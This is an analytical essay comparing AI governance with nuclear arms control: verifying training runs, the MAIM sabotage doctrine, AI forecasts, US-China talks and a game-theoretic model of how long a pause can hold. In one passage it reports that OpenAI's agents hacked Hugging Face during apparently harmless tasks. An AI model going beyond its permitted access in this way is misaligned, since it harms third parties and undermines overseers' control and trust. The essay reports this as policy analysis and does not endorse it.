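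Agreement about the danger did not bring a quick nuclear test ban, though, even though nobody doubted after August 1945 what an atomic bomb could do. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. On this view, states need a common interest as well as a common fear. If Stewart is right, however, AI negotiators must first agree about the danger, which nuclear negotiators did not have to do. An agreement could then take longer than 18 years, which would strengthen Schmidt's complaint about delay.

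Another objection is that the comparison wastes effort. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it "inflates expectations" and draws attention away from rules for particular sectors. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* defends using the comparison selectively, partly as a warning that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology. Both can be right, because rules for AI in hospitals or banks are useful but would do little about two governments racing each other.

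### What an inspector could check

Stewart also objected that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is relevant to Schmidt's 18-year figure because negotiators spent most of their serious negotiating time before 1963 arguing about detection.

| | Nuclear explosion | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can detect | Tremors, sound waves, radioactive debris | A data centre and its power use, but not what it is computing |
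| What an inspector could examine on site | The ground, for traces of a test | Chips, and any records of the work they did |
| What remains ambiguous | Whether a small tremor was an earthquake | Whether the computing was permitted |
| What is left afterwards | A crater or cavity, and fallout | A file that anyone who has it can copy |

The 1963 treaty banned only the nuclear tests that states could detect from a distance, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the building may serve customers one week and train a new model the next. A treaty that relied on outside observation would have to limit the buildings or their power supply, which would also restrict a great deal of harmless computing.

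Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He compared how states check three kinds of nuclear agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about secret sites. The United States and Russia have counted each other's weapons with satellites and, under some treaties, with visits. States check test bans with instruments that include an international network of 300 sensor stations.

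Baker found no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each kind, although few states are known to have attempted a serious violation. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's older inspections focused on facilities that states had declared, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules. An agency modelled on the IAEA might therefore open fairly soon but take decades to become effective.

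For AI, Baker considered only training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, with checking mechanisms built into the chips themselves. He worked through three obstacles:

- Companies and armed forces would fear that inspectors might steal data or software. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.
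- Inspections cost money and interrupt work. His rough estimate is that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less.
- Nobody has the legal authority or the habit of inspecting AI chips. In the nuclear case the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones, so he recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can expand quickly.

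Baker concluded that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Those preparations were substantial, because engineers still had to develop a secure and affordable way to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 had an easier start because seismographs already existed. Baker also expected states to tolerate less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons while they gave AI a low priority.

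Hatz's review covers further limits of the comparison. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips much as governments control uranium, but they note that chips give off no radiation and are harder to find. A trained model is also easier to spread than a bomb, and once someone releases or steals the file, counting chips will not recover it.

Two years after Baker's work, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* what states would need to halt large training runs. One of the team belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. They propose a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, audits of computing records, and hardware that stops working beyond a set limit. They consider the design sound but concede that parts of it, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use. Developers also keep finding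 ways to get the same ability from less computing, so an expert panel would have to keep lowering the limit.

Inspectors might have little time to detect a training run that breaks the rules. Proposals for regulation often limit a single training run to 10^25 operations and a cluster of chips to 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at its limit would reach the limit for a training run in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters run slower, but the few inspections a year that Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about would catch very little unless the chips kept a record that their owner could not alter.

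Verifying large training runs thus looks possible, but it depends on methods that engineers have yet to finish. Baker's advice to prepare these methods before there is a treaty fits Schmidt's worry about time, since engineers can do much of the work before diplomats meet.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In March 2025 Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which requires no inspectors. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

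Under MAIM, a government that tries to dominate the others by reaching superintelligence first must expect its rivals to attack the data centres or other infrastructure its project depends on. Its rivals would face the same threat if they tried, so if every government knows this, none should make the attempt. Hatz notes that the strategy's two other parts are making the United States more competitive through AI and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

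The main weakness of MAIM is that it depends on how well one state can see another's progress. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge from outside whether a data centre is weeks or years away from superintelligence. If it strikes too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project, and if it waits too long, the threat is worthless. MAIM therefore still requires verification, which each side has to do alone, with spies.

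The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as deterrence by "pre-emptive sabotage". It treats MAIM as a reason for international governance, because nobody can risk finding out what a MAIM catastrophe would do.

The signatories of the 1963 test ban agreed to a shared limit, whereas under MAIM nobody agrees to anything. Schmidt proposed his no-surprise treaty in January 2024 to avoid the danger of a rival's reaction, but fourteen months later he was relying on that reaction to keep the peace.

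The change makes some sense because Schmidt thinks time is short, and a threat takes less time to arrange than a treaty. He was also arguing against a race. A US congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project-style" effort in 2024, and Schmidt and his two co-authors warned that such a push for a superweapon "risks prompting hostile countermeasures", as Fortune reported. A defender could add that deterrence might prepare the way for an agreement, since Boudreaux and colleagues found that the Non-Proliferation Treaty originated in mutual vulnerability. But if the superpowers took two decades to get from the first bomb to that point, this route would not be quick either.

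### An "AI Hiroshima" and the Rome declaration

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, made the same comparison in *Britain’s place in the new world order* (2026), published with the think tank Chatham House on 6 July. She wrote that nuclear agreement "came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the technology at Hiroshima, and that governments must not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", as Stan (2026) reported in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*. She wanted the United States and China to help set rules.

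The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) prints a fuller passage, in which Cooper said that people had asked what would happen if the bomb "fell into the wrong hands". She was therefore partly concerned about the spread of the technology, which a test ban did little to stop.

Schmidt had said much the same in 2021. Cooper is right about the order of events, but her wording suggests that a catastrophe at least produces an agreement. The first result of Hiroshima was the Baruch Plan, which failed. An AI disaster might likewise leave governments more alarmed but no closer to a treaty, particularly if they blamed one another.

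Ten days after Cooper's essay, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). It came out of a three-day conference at the Vatican (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), dates the missed opportunity earlier than Schmidt or Cooper does. It says the world had its chance "when nuclear weapons were first being developed" and failed to take it, which would mean governments were already late in August 1945.

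The laureates also ask for more than Schmidt did in 2023. They support a UN scientific panel on AI, which is close to the body he wanted, but also call on governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI possible through verification and testing. They say no organisation should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop the process.

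The one new AI treaty they request is narrower and would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons, so that people keep meaningful control. Like the 1963 treaty, it would ban one dangerous activity and leave the rest of the technology alone. However, it would lack that treaty's great advantage, verification by foreign sensors, because sensors cannot show what software a government has installed in its nuclear command system.

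## Does AI leave governments less time?

Schmidt's remark depends on dangerous AI arriving in much less than 18 years and on governments needing about 18 years to agree on controlling it. If either claim is wrong, governments may have enough time. The dates below count forward from his November 2023 interview, using his forecasts and three ways of timing the test ban.

| Period, counted from November 2023 | Ends |
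|---|---|
| Two to four years, the shortest forecast Schmidt reported | Late 2025 to late 2027 |
| As long as the talks that began in Geneva in 1958 | August 2028 |
| Five to ten years, Schmidt's own forecast | Late 2028 to late 2033 |
| As long as from the Soviet proposal of 1955 to the treaty | February 2032 |
| 18 years | Late 2041 |

If Schmidt's forecast is right, the danger will come eight to 13 years before an 18-year negotiation would end. Negotiators who started at once and worked at the pace of 1958 to 1963 would have finished slightly before his earliest date, but nobody started then. At the same pace, talks starting in December 2026 would end in September 2031, around the middle of his range.

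### How soon dangerous AI could arrive

When Schmidt spoke, the typical forecast among AI researchers did not support him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047, six years after Schmidt's 18 years would end. But they also gave a 10 percent chance that this would happen by 2027, and AI could be dangerous long before it is better than people at nearly everything. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. According to Rendall and colleagues, many people now expect such systems within a decade, and a few think they already exist.

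AI agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest model.

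AI is also taking over part of the work of improving AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this continues, AI will improve faster than forecasts based on the pace of human research predict.

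None of this tests Schmidt's threshold, which was a computer that sets its own objectives. An agent that completes a freelance project is still pursuing a goal that someone gave it. An incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, comes closer. *Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks* (Wright, 2026) cites it as a sign of how unpredictably agents can behave on apparently harmless tasks. That still falls short of a machine setting its own objectives, so it is too early to say whether the "two to four years" forecast, which runs until late 2027, was right.

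Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view, telling the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that the debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He still considered language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence when he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company working on a different approach. He may be right about how such models learn, but they have since come to do a large share of the paid projects in the index, and a system can help someone break into a computer network without learning like an animal.

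Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a stronger objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon the effects arrive. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite argue similarly that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

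This argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth, which depend on millions of decisions to adopt the technology. It is less reassuring about attacks, because one capable group can misuse a model without waiting for everyone else to reorganise. How much time governments have therefore depends on the danger, and Schmidt named several. In his example of a computer with access to weapons, slow military procurement would give governments more time if armies really are slow to connect AI to their weapons.

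Overall, the evidence favours Schmidt's view that serious danger could come well before 2041, but it doesn't establish a particular year. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites forecasts by the AI Futures Project of the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median estimates lie between 9 and 18 months. The forecasters also allow for a much slower transition: depending on the forecast, they see a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 3.6 years or, at the other extreme, more than 15.5.

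### What governments have agreed since 2023

Eighteen years is relatively slow for a treaty on a dangerous technology. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature a little over nine years after Sputnik. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came 13 years after chemists first warned about them. Governments have moved faster on AI than in any of these cases, but only on measures that require little of them.

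| Step | Date | Time taken | Binding? | Limits frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 6 months from the first summit | No | Only at thresholds the companies choose |
| Council of Europe convention opens for signature | September 2024 | 2 years 5 months from the first negotiating session | Yes, on states that ratify | No |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | 1 year from the leaders' decision to talk about AI | No | No |
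| First full International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | 14 months from the first summit | No | No |
| UN scientific panel created | August 2025 | 11 months from the UN's decision in principle | No | No |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | 4 months from the Beijing summit | No | No |
| US-China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | 2 months from the Washington summit | No | No |

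The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than four weeks before Schmidt's interview. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This promise is the only entry in the table that could stop a frontier model, and no government can enforce it. Later summits focused less on safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the hosts of the New Delhi summit a year later chose AI's "impact" as their theme.

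The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence and does not limit how capable a system may be. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the largest models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act is a law within one bloc, and Schmidt's comparison was with an agreement between rivals.

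Schmidt's proposal for a panel has made much more progress than a treaty has. Governments at Bletchley had already commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so something like the panel he wanted was under way when he asked for it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created 22 months after Schmidt and Suleyman's article, is even closer to his proposal. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual assessment that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

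Schmidt's plan was to keep diplomats out, but the General Assembly appoints the panel's members, and the United States voted against the list in February 2026. The panel's remit also excludes military AI, which includes Schmidt's own example of catastrophe.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Wright doubts that President Trump feels bound by that agreement. Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe a "SICK conspiracy" that benefits China, yet his administration has negotiated with China about AI for much of 2026.

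The Beijing summit in May achieved little on AI. AI guardrails were on the agenda, but The Next Web considered Trump's account of the talks a procedural signal rather than a substantive announcement. A new Board of Trade appeared to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Talks became more concrete in September, when the US and China discussed AI during economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called this their first AI dialogue, though Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. After the September talks, Xi visited Washington, where the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a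 new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs", and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the unresolved questions.

The channel partly answers Schmidt's 2022 question, "Who do we call?" It resembles the "military hotline for AI" that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had proposed two weeks earlier. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would call for its use or what the two sides would have to tell each other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is also meant for things that have already gone wrong,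 so it does not provide the advance notice Schmidt wanted.

Starting with a hotline has a nuclear precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. A hotline is easy to accept because it restricts nothing, so agreeing on one is weak evidence that a treaty will follow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he also gave a narrower version, in which a human must be involved before any "major military operation". Many drone strikes could be covered by the first version but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans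 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

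Three years after Schmidt's remark, governments have signed no binding international limit on frontier AI. Three years is far too short a time to show that such a limit would take 18. The situation resembles the years before 1958, when states made proposals and statements about a test ban but had not begun to negotiate a treaty.

### Calls in 2026 to slow down

Most of the pressure for limits has come from outside governments, much of it from inside the AI industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders called for an international ban on superintelligence, with punishments like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The same month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called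 for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier AI developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to their advantage.

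Congress could pass these laws without waiting for China, but they may do little to delay dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that this would postpone such capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### How long a pause could hold

A country that slows down alone may also make matters worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modelled a rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period, that lets researchers use only models that are some months old. In the model, the rule cut the chance that the leading country's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent. But when a rival kept racing, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rose from 80 to 87 percent, because the rival's less safe programme could catch up late, when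 AI is most dangerous.

Gan mainly asks how long a mutual pause would last. Suppose two countries stop making their AI more capable, and the one that is behind then cheats. It gains ground through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. The leader has until the other country catches up to discover the cheating and restart its own work. Gan calls this period the response window.

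In the simplest version of the model, the leader starts ahead by a gap G. Each month, the follower's own research closes an amount *a*, and copying closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap. Catching up takes ln(1 + dG/a) / d months. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower can catch up by cheating, because both countries keep adding chips even though nobody's AI improves. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity, which has diminishing returns, doubles every 12. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74.

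Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that shrinking window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheat who is caught in time also ends up with 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance *p* of being caught satisfies:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This gives a *p* of about 32 percent. Inspectors must work harder to reach it as the window shortens, which raises the cost of monitoring. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan chose, the bill reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for monitoring.

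| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a government that cheated could catch up. A 32 percent chance of being caught may deter a government that weighs its payoffs as Gan assumes, but it is little protection against one that cheats anyway, since 68 percent of attempts would succeed.

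Gan acknowledges that he assumed the inputs. No evidence determines how much a country values survival or control, and he chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. The six-month gap is easier to defend, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. But the dates depend heavily on the other inputs. The payoffs above are based on fairly mild risks. When Gan instead used the risks from his own scenario, in which unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, it could hold only until month 0.1, or about three days.

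The direction of the result is more dependable than the dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a secret programme can catch up sooner. A treaty that also capped the number of chips could slow or stop this trend, but inspectors would then have to find the chips.

Finke recommends that such a treaty run for a fixed term, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That notice period is short compared with most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites, but the 1963 test ban treaty requires only three months.

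Gan counts time from the start of a pause, so his figures measure how long an agreement could hold, not how long diplomats would need to reach one. By comparison, the nuclear moratorium of 1958 lasted 34 months. Slow negotiation could still shorten a later pause if the rivals become more evenly matched. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without copying. At his standard monitoring cost, no agreement between the two can start. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, Washington and Beijing still have some time before their computing power is equal.
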